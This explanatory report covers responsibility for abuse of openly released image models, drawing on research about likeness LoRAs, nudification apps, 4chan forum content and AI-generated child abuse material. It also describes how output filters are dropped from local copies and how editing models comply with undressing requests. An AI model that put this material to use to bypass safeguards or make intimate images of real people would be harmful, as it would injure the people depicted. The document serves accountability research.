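# Who answers for harmful fine-tunes of openly released image models

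## How does an openly released image model become a tool for fake nudes?

An image model is a program that makes pictures from a written description. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and take requests over the internet. Others publish the model itself, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The best-known published model is Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released in August 2022. People use such models for illustration, advertising, architecture and teaching, but some also use them to make sexual pictures of children and of real adults who never agreed to it. How far the company that published the model should answer for those pictures depends partly on what it supplied, what somebody else added, and who could have noticed or stopped it.

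*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces faked nudes from hand editing in Photoshop through the early neural networks of the 2010s. Those methods took skill or time, or gave results that viewers could easily spot. In 2022 image generators became realistic and flexible enough that making fakes took much less skill, and Stability AI's release let ordinary people run such a generator on their own computers.

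### What counts as NCII and CSAM

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) here means a sexual image of a real person generated without that person's consent, though elsewhere the term also covers genuine photographs shared without permission. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey from the United States standards agency, includes intimate digital depictions of an identifiable person's body or body parts. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a United States federal law, is narrower. According to *BODYBENCH* (2026), a study of defences against nudification, the Act covers a picture only if it shows exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts and viewers can identify the person by face, general likeness or something like a tattoo, which excludes nudes of invented people.

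A fake nude can harm the person in it even if no one believes it is real. Ding and Suresh (2025) point out in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that many fakes are watermarked or labelled as fake, and that the people in them still suffer damage to their health, reputation and relationships. Ding and Suresh class these fakes as a form of image-based sexual abuse, alongside threats to distribute intimate pictures.

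Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes generated images as well as photographs. United States federal law bans any sexually explicit depiction of a minor, regardless of consent, so investigators can keep databases of known illegal images for automatic comparison. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of adults is different because the same picture may be lawful or abusive depending on whether the person agreed, which the picture doesn't show. Filters and human reviewers can therefore look for CSAM by content alone, but this doesn't work for NCII.

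### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the models at issue are diffusion models. The developer takes a picture from the training set, mixes random noise into it, and has a neural network estimate what noise went in. The training program measures the error and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over a huge number of pictures, with amounts of noise that range from a light dusting to total static. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, give the quantity that training drives down. In simplified notation it is

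loss = average of ‖ε − N(z, t, y)‖²

where ε is the noise the program really added, z the noisy picture, t the stage of noising, y the text description, and N the network's estimate.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static. The network estimates the noise in it, the program removes some of that noise, and the cycle repeats between 25 and 1,000 times in the models of that period. Each pass makes the static look a little more like the kind of picture the network was trained on. The program does not look up a stored photograph.

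Rombach and colleagues do the denoising on a compressed version of the picture, because most of the data in a digital image records detail that nobody can see. A decoder then expands the result to full size. If the compression shrinks each side by a factor of eight, the network has one sixty-fourth as many positions to work on. This reduction is part of why such models can run on a home computer. To steer the picture toward a description, a text encoder turns the description into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). At several layers, the network matches each region of the half-formed picture against those vectors and draws most heavily on the ones that fit. The same mechanism accepts other kinds of guidance, including an existing picture, so a diffusion model can also redraw part of a photograph and leave the rest alone, which is called inpainting.

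### Weights, and the filter outside them

Everything the network learned in training is stored in its weights, a very large collection of numbers arranged in tables called matrices. Publishing a model means publishing a file that contains these weights. Anyone who has the file can run the full model with freely available code, and the file sends no information back to the developer.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) distinguishes closed from open image models by where they run. Every request to a closed model goes through the developer's own service, where the developer can inspect or refuse it. With an open-weight model, the user runs and modifies the model on a local device, and the developer sees none of this activity.

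Stability AI shipped Stable Diffusion 1.0 with a filter. It was a classifier, a separate program that checked each finished picture and blocked the ones it classified as sexual. Kamachee and colleagues call it trivial to disable. The classifier ran only after the diffusion model had made the picture, so the model didn't need it to work. A company that runs both programs on its own server can give customers only the pictures that pass the filter, but someone who runs them on a home computer also controls the code that joins them and can run the diffusion model without the classifier.

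In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 5,940 pairs of picture and instruction to an image-editing model from the Chinese company Alibaba, once through Alibaba's online service and once on a downloaded copy. The service blocked 6.8% of all requests, and 61.9% of those that began from an unsafe sexual image. The downloaded copy blocked nothing, because Alibaba's filter, which was not strict, was part of the service and not of the published weights.

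A developer can also try to build the protection into the weights, by keeping sexual images out of the training data or by altering the finished model. Deleting a line of code does not undo that kind of protection, but further training may.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small new set of examples. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of someone who wants better pictures of livestock and trains a general model further on photographs of cows. The general model is the base model, the company that trained and published it is the original releaser, the person who fine-tunes it is a modifier, and the result is a model variant.

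In its plain form, fine-tuning may change every number in the model, and the variant is as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheap alternative. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it at Microsoft for language models, and image modifiers took it up later. Their guess was that adapting a trained network to a new task requires a change of a fairly simple kind, one that a pair of thin matrices can express. For each matrix W that the modifier wants to adapt, the new matrix is

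W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W stays frozen. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The rank r is the width of B and the height of A. A small rank leaves few numbers to train and limits the possible changes. The constant α sets the strength of the change. B starts as all zeros, so the variant at first behaves exactly like the base model and departs from it gradually during training.

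A matrix with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns holds 9,437,184 numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning could alter all of them. LoRA trains a smaller set, whose size is the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. With a rank of 16, that is 16 × (3,072 + 3,072) = 98,304 numbers, about 1% of the full matrix.

Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices in GPT-3, a large language model, at rank 4, which cut the file to be stored from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred such variants plus one copy of the base model take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35,000 gigabytes for a hundred full copies. For image models, Hawkins and colleagues found claims in guides and model descriptions that as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on consumer equipment were enough to adapt a model. Rombach and colleagues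 put the training of the strongest diffusion models before theirs at 150 to 1,000 days of processor time. Someone who modifies a released model does not have to repeat or pay for its original training.

A LoRA file cannot make an image by itself. The 98,304 numbers in the example are a correction to a matrix that somebody else spent heavily to produce. Every picture from a LoRA variant therefore uses the original releaser's work, which supplies most of the numbers. These proportions don't measure blame, since the 1% that the modifier adds may be precisely what makes the picture show a particular woman. The arithmetic supports only the narrower claim that the modifier's part is cheap, quick and easy to copy, and that it depends on having the base model. That dependence can become hard to see, because a modifier can carry out the addition once and share W′ as a complete model. Anyone who downloads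 that copy no longer needs to visit the original releaser's page.

### Three routes to an abusive image

NCII needs a recognisable person and sexual content, and a base model may be poor at producing either. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studies a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request and post NCII. It notes that the Stable Diffusion models could produce sexual images from simple requests but were poor at depicting particular named people.

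A likeness variant lets the model depict a particular person. The modifier trains it on pictures of that person, as few as three to twenty depending on the method, until it can place them in scenes that never happened. The modifier has knowingly chosen this subject, who may also be a victim. But the file need not contain anything sexual. The training pictures can be ordinary publicity photographs, and the sexual content can come from the base model or from another modifier's file used at the same time. The modifier can therefore say that the variant was only a portrait tool, and in some cases this may be true.

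A modifier can also make a sexual-content variant by training the model on sexual images in general, with no particular person in mind. Wanting such a variant can be lawful, and Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) say explicitly in *Unmoderated by Design*, a highly critical report for the organisation AI Forensics, that they take no position against erotic content as such. The variant produces NCII when a user gives it a photograph of a real person and has it redraw the body but keep the face. Cui and colleagues stress that one photograph is now enough. When abuse required many clear pictures, celebrities were the convenient targets. Now a classmate with a single public photo can be targeted too, without the modifier ever learning their name.

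In the remaining route, nobody modifies the model. An image-editing model changes a photograph according to a written instruction, such as to remove the background, repair scratches or make it evening. A request to undress the person in the photograph takes the same form, and the model may carry it out if nothing in or around its weights prevents it. Bouchaud and Semenzin gave one plain request of this kind, with an artificial portrait, to nine models behind popular editing demos, and seven complied. They do not say whether all nine were unmodified. Yang and colleagues did test an unmodified model, which refused nothing, but they recorded only whether it returned a picture, not what the picture showed. Neither test is conclusive alone, but together they make it hard to doubt that some editing models will do this as published.

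The original releaser of a model can argue that it published a general-purpose tool and somebody else made it harmful. This defence fits likeness variants well and sexual-content variants fairly well, because in both cases someone deliberately changed the weights. It doesn't apply to an editing model that complies with requests for fake nudes as released. In that case, those who could be responsible are the user who made the request, whoever offered the user the model without a filter, and the company that trained the capability and published it. This doesn't prove that the company is to blame. The user still picked the victim and typed the instruction, and arguably any tool that can change clothing is close to one that can remove it. But anyone who places all the responsibility on modifiers has to explain who is responsible when nobody modified the model.

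Open release accounts for only part of the problem. Closed models can be misused in the same way. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the closed model of Elon Musk's company xAI, used its image-editing feature to sexualise photographs of real people, and Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Unlike the developer of an openly released model, however, xAI can change its service for every user at once. Some fake nudes are also made without the big image generators. Ding and Suresh describe nearly 200 nudification tools built on small face-swapping and undressing programs that independent developers have circulated since 2017. Somebody therefore has to check whether a given picture traces back to Stable Diffusion or any other published base model.

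### Who can see and control what after release

NIST divides the life of a synthetic image into creation, publication and consumption. Nearly everything relevant here happens during creation, which Kamachee and colleagues break down into a supply chain: the original releaser, the model hub, the modifier, the app operator and the user.

The **original releaser** has the most control before anyone downloads the model. It chooses the training data and safeguards, and can first offer the model through its own service to see how people use it. After publication it has very little control left. It can count downloads and look at publicly posted variants, as anyone can. It can release a safer version, but it cannot recall copies of the old one. It can forbid abuse in the licence, though Kamachee and colleagues consider such terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model. The original releaser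 also gives up the controls that OpenAI kept over DALL-E 2, which it released as a closed service four months before Stable Diffusion. OpenAI filtered requests and finished images, suspended suspicious accounts, and kept updating the system as new problems appeared.

A **model hub** is a site where people share models and variants, such as Hugging Face or Civitai. Its operators can see the files, their names, tags and descriptions, the accounts behind them and the number of downloads. They can refuse an upload, delete a file or ban an account. They cannot see the pictures that people make after downloading, and they may not know what a file does without running it. Peilin Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Models, Open Risks* that some models looked benign on the hub and showed unsafe behaviour only under systematic testing. Copies can also survive elsewhere after a file is deleted.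 Of the sexual variants that Cui and colleagues traced to one archive site, 63.0% had disappeared from their original host at least once and were still available. Hugging Face also runs demonstrations of models on its own computers, where it is in a much stronger position because both the request and the picture pass through them.

The **modifier** knows what went into the variant and usually what it is for, which is more than the original releaser or the hub can know. The modifier also decides whether to publish it. After that, the modifier can't track what happens to the variant any better than the original releaser can, because other people can download it, train it further and upload the result under a new name. After a few rounds, the file's ancestry may be hard to establish.

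The **app operator** puts a model behind a website, a phone app or a chat bot, so that customers need no technical knowledge. Apart from the user, only the operator is involved at the moment of abuse. Its computers receive the photograph and the instruction and send back the result, and it can check any of these, keep records or shut an account. It can also install an output filter, which would work just as it would on the original releaser's own servers. Some operators run general editing tools and have neglected to install one. Others sell undressing as the product, and a filter would block what they sell.

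The **user** chooses the person and asks for the picture. A user who runs the model at home does this unobserved, so Cui and colleagues conclude that no single entity can monitor or prevent misuse once a model is public. Two people can also split this last role. On the board they studied, one member would post an ordinary photograph and say what they wanted, and another who had the hardware and skill would generate the image and post it in reply. The member who generated the image was working from a stranger's photograph, at the request of someone who might know the victim personally but never use a model.

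## How much abuse comes from modified open models, and which base models does it start from?

Nobody knows what share of all NCII and AI-generated CSAM comes from modified open models. Much of it is made in private, and a finished picture rarely carries a reliable record of the model that produced it. Researchers have therefore counted variants on public model hubs, pictures on one public forum, and material that reaches a British hotline. The forum gives the most direct evidence, with more than half of its pictures and videos coming from model families with openly published weights. The link between commercial nudification apps and any particular base model is mostly inferred.

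### Likeness variants on the model hubs

Hawkins and colleagues collected the public records of every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times in total. Four-fifths of the models were LoRA files. Almost all were meant to produce photographic images of an identifiable person, usually named in the title, so the researchers used the tag to identify likeness variants. Uploaders applied the tag loosely, since more than 1,000 of the variants also had Instagram tags and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. About half of the 2,804 accounts involved had uploaded a single variant, and one had uploaded 975.

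It is much harder to say how many of these files were meant for NCII. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages, and the researchers generated no pictures themselves, for ethical reasons, so they had only tags and descriptions to go on. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the variants and "nude" on 0.2%. Neither number is a good estimate, because uploaders who want a file to stay on the site have a reason to leave such words out, and "sexy" could also describe a red-carpet portrait. A few uploaders were more open, including one who explained that the variant leaned towards sexual pictures because the training pictures were sexual.

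The finding that 96% of likeness variants target women comes from a smaller sample. To build it, the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, excluded those with few downloads, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. They judged that 2,083 depicted real people, of whom 2,008 were women. The 96% figure doesn't strictly describe all 34,439 files on Civitai, though 97 of the 100 most downloaded of those files depict women.

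Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image model, in August 2024. By the end of that year, 29% of the Flux variants in the hand-labelled sample depicted real people, compared with 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants. Uploads of celebrity variants to Civitai jumped in the month of the release and reached almost 2,400 in December. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to better pictures and cheaper LoRA training. The timing fits that explanation, but selecting variants by name excludes any titled only with the subject's name, which may have affected the two families unequally. Variants depicting real people had similar download totals on Civitai, with 721,705 for Flux and 759,049 for Stable Diffusion.

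The claim that training a variant takes only 15 minutes assumes 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Hawkins and colleagues did not train a variant to check such claims, and some of the most popular variants were reportedly trained on around 200 pictures, far more than the 20 mentioned elsewhere. Hawkins and colleagues consider this equipment widely accessible, whereas Cui and colleagues, in their study of 4chan, describe 24 gigabytes as out of reach for many users. Only the person who makes a variant has to train it, which makes this disagreement less important. Cui and colleagues give 8 gigabytes as enough to run SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, so people who download a variant can use a much cheaper machine.

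Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected the records of 231,252 models and 40.6 million user-posted images on Civitai, up to January 2025. They found the site's "person of interest" flag on 33,804 add-on files, or 15.27% of all such files. This is within 2% of the figure Hawkins and colleagues got from uploaders' tags. The agreement supports the order of magnitude, but the two counts largely cover the same files, so they shouldn't be added together. Both predate Civitai's ban on likenesses of real people.

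Wagner and Cetinic then tried to identify the people depicted by extracting names from the file titles and asking three language models who each person was. They kept an entry only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. After merging duplicates, they had 8,243 individuals. Actors were the largest group among both men and women, and adult performers came second among women. The method can only recognise people with a public record, so a variant depicting somebody's classmate or former partner would be missing from the results.

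They also found that the share of posted images rated not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. These figures are weak evidence about NCII, because the ratings came partly from software that wrongly flags women more often than men, and the pictures include drawings and invented people. They do show that many of the site's users wanted not-safe-for-work images from open models.

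At least 21 of the 30 most downloaded add-on files were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version. Older files have had longer to collect downloads, which favours older base models. One of the 30, with more than 360,000 downloads, was built for SDXL and had a name that referred to nudification. Wagner and Cetinic also asked the ten most popular full models for a picture of a woman and a picture of a man, with no further description. Most of the women were nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The unmodified Stable Diffusion models also showed a gender bias, but a weaker one. The demonstration was small and used a single random starting point, but it suggests that modifiers strengthened a tendency the base models already had.

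### Why downloads measure neither pictures nor victims

A download shows only that someone copied a file. That person may have used it thousands of times or never, and the pictures may or may not have been sexual. Neither the hub nor the original releaser sees what happens next, so nobody can add up what people made with the file. Download counts also miss copies that people pass to each other privately. Civitai reports downloads over a file's lifetime, while Hugging Face reports only the latest month, so their counts aren't directly comparable.

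Use is also very uneven. The likeness variants on Civitai averaged about 430 downloads each, but the hundred most popular, 0.3% of the files, accounted for almost a tenth of all downloads. On 4chan, 61 regular producers who posted under usernames accounted for a fifth of all the abusive items that Cui and colleagues found. The most active of them posted 780 items in 41 days. Download counts may not reflect this level of output, because such a producer might have downloaded each file only once.

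The number of model variants on a hub is a poor measure of the number of victims. Several modifiers may make variants of the same actress, so there can be far more files than famous people depicted. File counts understate the number of private individuals affected, because one sexual-content variant, downloaded once, can produce nudes of any number of people from their photographs, and none of their names will appear on a hub.

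Some counts of abuse start from the people depicted. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union on 160 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures or covert photographs. The search linked 138 women, about one in fourteen of the women searched for, and nine men to deepfake pornography. Some of these links were only leftover search results or pages that pointed to a nudification app. Shultz mentions a downloadable model variant made to produce a person's likeness in only one case, though the search was not designed to find models.

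In Britain, children can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* records 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures measure harm more directly than any download figure, but some of the pictures may not have been AI-generated, and many victims never learn that a picture exists.

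### The models behind the pictures on 4chan

Cui and colleagues counted images and videos rather than model files. They collected 3,661 threads from 4chan's Adult Requests board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. They used software to remove non-sexual images and separate AI-generated images from real photographs. They then used a detector, which they had trained on 206 images, to look for real photographs in which only the clothed parts had changed. This left 15,902 abusive images. They also counted all 8,203 videos, because more than 98% of a sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content, bringing the total to 24,105 items.

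To identify the models, the team took the top candidate from Hive's commercial detector, which ranks likely sources. Stable Diffusion and SDXL together accounted for 42.4% of the fully generated images (the study's abstract has 42.7%), and Flux for 15.3%. Wan, an open-weight video model from Alibaba, accounted for 66.5% of the videos, and Hunyuan, a similar model from Tencent, for 7.3%. These shares come to about 13,900 of the 24,105 items, or 58%.

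That figure has several weaknesses. The study reports no test of how accurately the detector identifies the model, as opposed to distinguishing AI images from real ones. It leaves 2,363 undressed photographs unattributed because the detector often classifies them as real. Alibaba also sells access to versions of Wan through its own service, so an item attributed to Wan may not come from a downloaded copy. The detector also identifies only the model family, not whether anyone had modified the model.

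Other parts of the study provide the evidence for modification. Users of the board had shared links to 4,216 variants that still worked. Publishers described 1,451 of these variants as sexual, and 864 of the sexual ones were LoRA files of specific people. SDXL also produced 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the images of private individuals, as one would expect if people used ready-made likeness variants for celebrities and other methods for everyone else. For video, the gap was smaller and reversed, with Wan producing 61.0% of the celebrity videos and 70.7% of the others. A video model can animate a single photograph, so the user doesn't need a variant of the person.

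The studies give quite different shares for the same two families of base model:

| What the researchers counted | Stable Diffusion family | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness variants selected by model name, to the end of 2024 (Hawkins and colleagues) | 39% | 61% |
| Variants shared on the 4chan board (Cui and colleagues) | 35.9% (SDXL alone) | 29.5% |
| Fully generated sexual images on the board (Cui and colleagues) | 42.4% | 15.3% |

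The top row adds up to 100% only because Hawkins and colleagues looked at no other models. In the other two rows, Flux was the base of almost 30% of the shared variants but only about 15% of the images, so even an accurate count of files would be a poor guide to what people make with them.

Private individuals made up 55.8% of the targets on the board, and 60.3% of those in videos. They were also the targets of 74.7% of requests, though the researchers could match replies to fewer than a quarter of all requests. Cui and colleagues describe this as a shift from earlier research, which had found only 4.7%. Part of the difference must come from where researchers looked. One of the main earlier studies examined a marketplace that allowed only celebrities, and the hubs favour famous subjects because more people want those files. The classifier used to separate celebrities from private individuals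 was right on 88% of 100 test images, and it would count a minor public figure it failed to recognise as private. Even so, a majority of private targets on a board that didn't restrict targets to celebrities is strong evidence that counts of likeness variants miss a large group of victims.

The board also attracts people who run models at home, which favours open models. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group cited by Cui and colleagues, estimated that users of the closed model Grok made about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children, over 11 days around the same time. That is more than 11,000 an hour, well above the peak of 7,751 an hour that other researchers cite for the same episode, so the two estimates must have counted differently. On either figure, one closed service produced far more in days than the board did in six weeks. The 58% therefore describes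 one community, and Shultz reports that its board closed in May 2026.

### AI-generated CSAM

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that assesses reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), searches for it and works to have it removed. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024.

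The number of still images, by contrast, seems to have fallen. The IWF's total for 2024 and 2025 together is 15,036, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them stills. For 2025, the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 stills, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded that year. The analysts think offenders may have moved from stills to video as several open video models came out during 2025. But the IWF doesn't record this systematically, and it says its totals also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

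The number of stills then rose again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025 (slightly below the IWF's other figure for that year). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, states that the new figures exclude video, so they can't be compared with the 8,029. The growth looks steeper because 2025 was a low year for stills, but the pace is still nearly double that of 2024.

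None of these totals is broken down by model. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open systems "the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM", because they run locally and without moderation. This is the judgement of IWF analysts, based on what they see in offenders' forums. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, they found 202 models for download, some of which could reproduce the likeness of identified abuse victims or child actors. Members of such forums warn each other against cloud services, where a company could trace them, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use one.

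This is good evidence about organised offenders who care about staying anonymous, but weaker evidence about everybody else. The same analysts describe chatbot sites that generate abuse images on request and advertise on social media, and schoolchildren who used nudification apps on their classmates. People who use these sites and apps may not know which model they are using. The IWF also can't see files that offenders keep offline or exchange over encrypted connections, and it expects the true number of abusive variants to be much higher than the number it finds.

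Little of this abuse is visible on the public hubs. Hawkins and colleagues came across no variants on Civitai for generating photographic pictures of minors. But Wagner and Cetinic could read the training captions of some popular variants, and about 5.6% of those variants had captions with terms that usually denote sexualised depictions of minors. Many of those captions came from automatic tagging software with a vocabulary taken from an anime site, so the people who made the variants may not have written or even read them.

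### What runs inside the nudification apps

In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Cassidy Gibson and colleagues audited 20 websites that sell nudification. According to Cui and colleagues' summary of the audit, using the sites took almost no technical skill, some sites could also place the person pictured in sexual poses, and prices started at $0.06 an image. The model runs on the operator's server, so the customer can't see it.

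Some tools, including the editing demonstrations on Hugging Face that AI Forensics tested, run on identifiable models. Most of those models complied with a request to undress someone. Shultz reports the organisation's estimate that 95% of attempts to sexualise someone with the site's most-used editing tools targeted women, and 6.7% targeted children. These are general editing tools, not commercial nudification apps.

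The older face-swapping and undressing programs that Ding and Suresh describe are not built on Stable Diffusion. The most popular face-swapping program was trained on a dataset about 28,000 times smaller than Stable Diffusion's, and viewers can often tell that its results are fake. One of the undressing programs worked only on pictures of women because its developer had trained it only on those. Besides the nudification tools built on such programs, Ding and Suresh count over 1,700 paid services that make fakes to order. They rely on earlier lists and reporting for both the tools and the services and did not inspect the apps, so their paper is better evidence about the programs than about what any given app runs today.

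For most commercial apps, the claim that they run on a modified open model is an inference, but a reasonable one. The weights are free, the operator can remove any filter, and no outside company can cut off the service. Operators can also more easily charge six cents an image if they don't have to pay another company for each one. The IWF's analysts have noticed that nudification apps can now make sexual videos from one photograph, which suggests that some operators have switched from the older programs to recent video models.

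None of these points identifies a base model. An operator could instead train its own small model, keep using an old program, or pass customers' requests to a closed service and try to get around its filter. Cui and colleagues saw 4chan users do the last of these with general-purpose services, but only in a few cases. Their attribution figures don't help much because they exclude undressed photographs, the typical product of these apps. An investigator would probably need access to the operator's server or code to establish which company's model an app depends on.

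## Does it matter what the original developer trained the model on?

Identifying the base model behind an abusive picture does not show that its original developer did anything wrong. But the developer chose the training pictures and could have left the pornography out. Removing chosen kinds of pictures before training is called training-data filtering. The history of Stable Diffusion suggests that filtering can change what people use a model for, but experiments suggest that anyone willing to fine-tune an image model can quickly undo much of the effect.

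### LAION-5B and the versions of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI trained the first Stable Diffusion models, known together as version 1, on pictures from LAION-5B. This is a public list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. A group called LAION compiled it automatically, and Stability AI funded the work, according to 404 Media. The pictures included pornography, and Kamachee and colleagues describe the training of version 1 as relatively indiscriminate.

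Version 2.0 followed in November 2022, three months after the first release. Fortune (2022) reported that it made larger and better pictures, but that users found it harder to get sexual images or likenesses of celebrities. Stability AI had used LAION's detector to score each training picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe, and had removed those above a cut-off. Microsoft's listing for version 2.1 gives the cut-off as 0.1 and describes it as conservative. A cut-off that low also removes many pictures that the detector scores as probably harmless.

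Many users were angry, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* lists the removal of most sexual content among the reasons. One forum user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues called the model "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content" (NSFW means "not safe for work"). Users also complained that version 2.0 drew people badly, clothed or not. Weights & Biases, which makes software for training models, explained that this was because the filter had thrown out so many ordinary pictures of people. Stability AI kept the filter in version 2.1 but loosened it to discard fewer harmless pictures. The figure of 0.1 in Microsoft's listing is therefore probably left over from 2.0.

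In December 2023, Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained CSAM. The observatory compared hashes, short codes that software computes from a file, and checked only part of the dataset (SiliconANGLE, *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset*, 2023). It found at least 1,008 instances, and there may be thousands more (Bloomberg Law, *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says*, 2023). LAION took its datasets down and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

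404 Media found public chats from before the discovery in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility that their datasets had picked up CSAM. The AI Incident Database reproduces an account of an August 2022 warning on Hugging Face about one suspicious entry. A LAION engineer replied to it the following March.

Training a model on a record of a real child's abuse is wrong however little the model learns from it. But the 1,008 pictures probably explain little of what Stable Diffusion could produce. They were about one in five million of the five billion pictures, though the true number may have been several times higher. The model had also learned from far more lawful pornography and from ordinary pictures of children, and experiments described below suggest that an image model can combine the two.

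Thiel singled out version 1.5, the last of the version 1 models, and, according to The Decoder, called for an end to its distribution. The filtered versions had been available for about a year by then, but Thiel found that version 1.5 was still the most popular model for explicit images. It stayed popular, and most of the 30 top add-on files that Wagner and Cetinic later recorded on Civitai were made for it.

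### Comparing three generations

Kamachee and colleagues use these releases to test filtering. They searched Civitai for three sexual terms under each generation of Stable Diffusion, including SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. They also compared the number of variants tagged not-safe-for-work with the number of other variants. The last column of this table is derived from their ratios.

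| Base model | Results for three sexual terms | Variants tagged not safe for work | Ratio to other variants | Implied number of other variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | at least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 128 | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | at least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Version 1 has about 200 times as many sexual variants as version 2, but it also has about 80 times as many variants of every other kind. Most of the gap exists because hardly anyone built anything on version 2, so the 200-fold figure overstates the evidence for the filter. The ratio of sexual variants to others is about 2.5 times as high for version 1 as for version 2, which is a safer measure of the difference specific to sexual content.

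The filter may also explain some of the general lack of interest. Users who wanted nudity stayed with version 1, and so did users who wanted well-drawn hands and faces. But Stability AI replaced the text encoder at the same time, and The Decoder reports that the company's head, Emad Mostaque, blamed this change when popular prompts stopped working. Version 1 also had a three-month head start, during which users built tools around it. The versions differed in picture quality and licence too. Kamachee and colleagues accept that model design and user preferences may have contributed.

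SDXL is even weaker evidence. Stability AI's technical report gives no details about sexual content in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company resumed training on sexual images after the backlash. This is plausible, but part of the reason to believe it is that people made so much sexual content with SDXL, so that fact can't also be evidence that unfiltered data led to sexual use.

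### The case against the developers of video models

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers of video models are now repeating this history. They identified ten families of open-weight video models that had each passed 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. They counted how often each came up in three general and three sexual forums on Reddit, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's files. If a model's share of the sexual results was larger than its share of the other results, they classified it as disproportionately used for sexual content.

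Alibaba's Wan and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion dominated the sexual forums, where together they made up 86% of the results, compared with 40% in the general forums. Wan alone accounted for 62% of the sexual video variants on Civitai and the archive, and for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai.

The evidence of disproportionate use is weaker. Kamachee and colleagues name Wan, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as models used disproportionately for sexual content, but only Wan fits that description in every comparison. Wan also accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos on Civitai, so its share of sexual videos there mostly reflects its overall popularity. LTX-Video had more than its share of sexual variants, but far less than its share of sexual videos and forum results.

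The counts are also rough. Some of the search terms, such as "Cosmos" and "mochi", are ordinary words, so a few results may be unrelated to the models. Searching for NCII itself raised ethical and legal problems, so Kamachee and colleagues counted sexual content in general and assumed that NCII follows the same pattern. That assumption has independent support for Wan, because Cui and colleagues attributed most of the abusive videos on the 4chan board to that model.

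Kamachee and colleagues compare two image models from 2022, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data and kept the model's weights private. Researchers later got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of particular people. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on barely filtered data and published the weights, and the model became a standard tool for making NCII. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the training data, because the companies also differed in whether they released the weights.

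The argument that the harm was foreseeable builds on what happened with Stable Diffusion, which any developer could know about by 2025. Researchers had also published ways to reduce the risk, such as filtering training data and adding safeguards after training. A developer who trains a realistic video model without effective filtering, adds no adequate safeguards and publishes the weights can therefore expect people to use it to make non-consensual intimate imagery. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such a developer contributes to harm it could have reduced, even though someone else makes the abusive variant.

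They then looked for signs that developers had taken these precautions. In the technical reports and licences of the ten models they found very little:

| Precaution | What the developers of the ten models reported |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material from training data | One sentence for Wan; an email about CogVideoX that gave no details |
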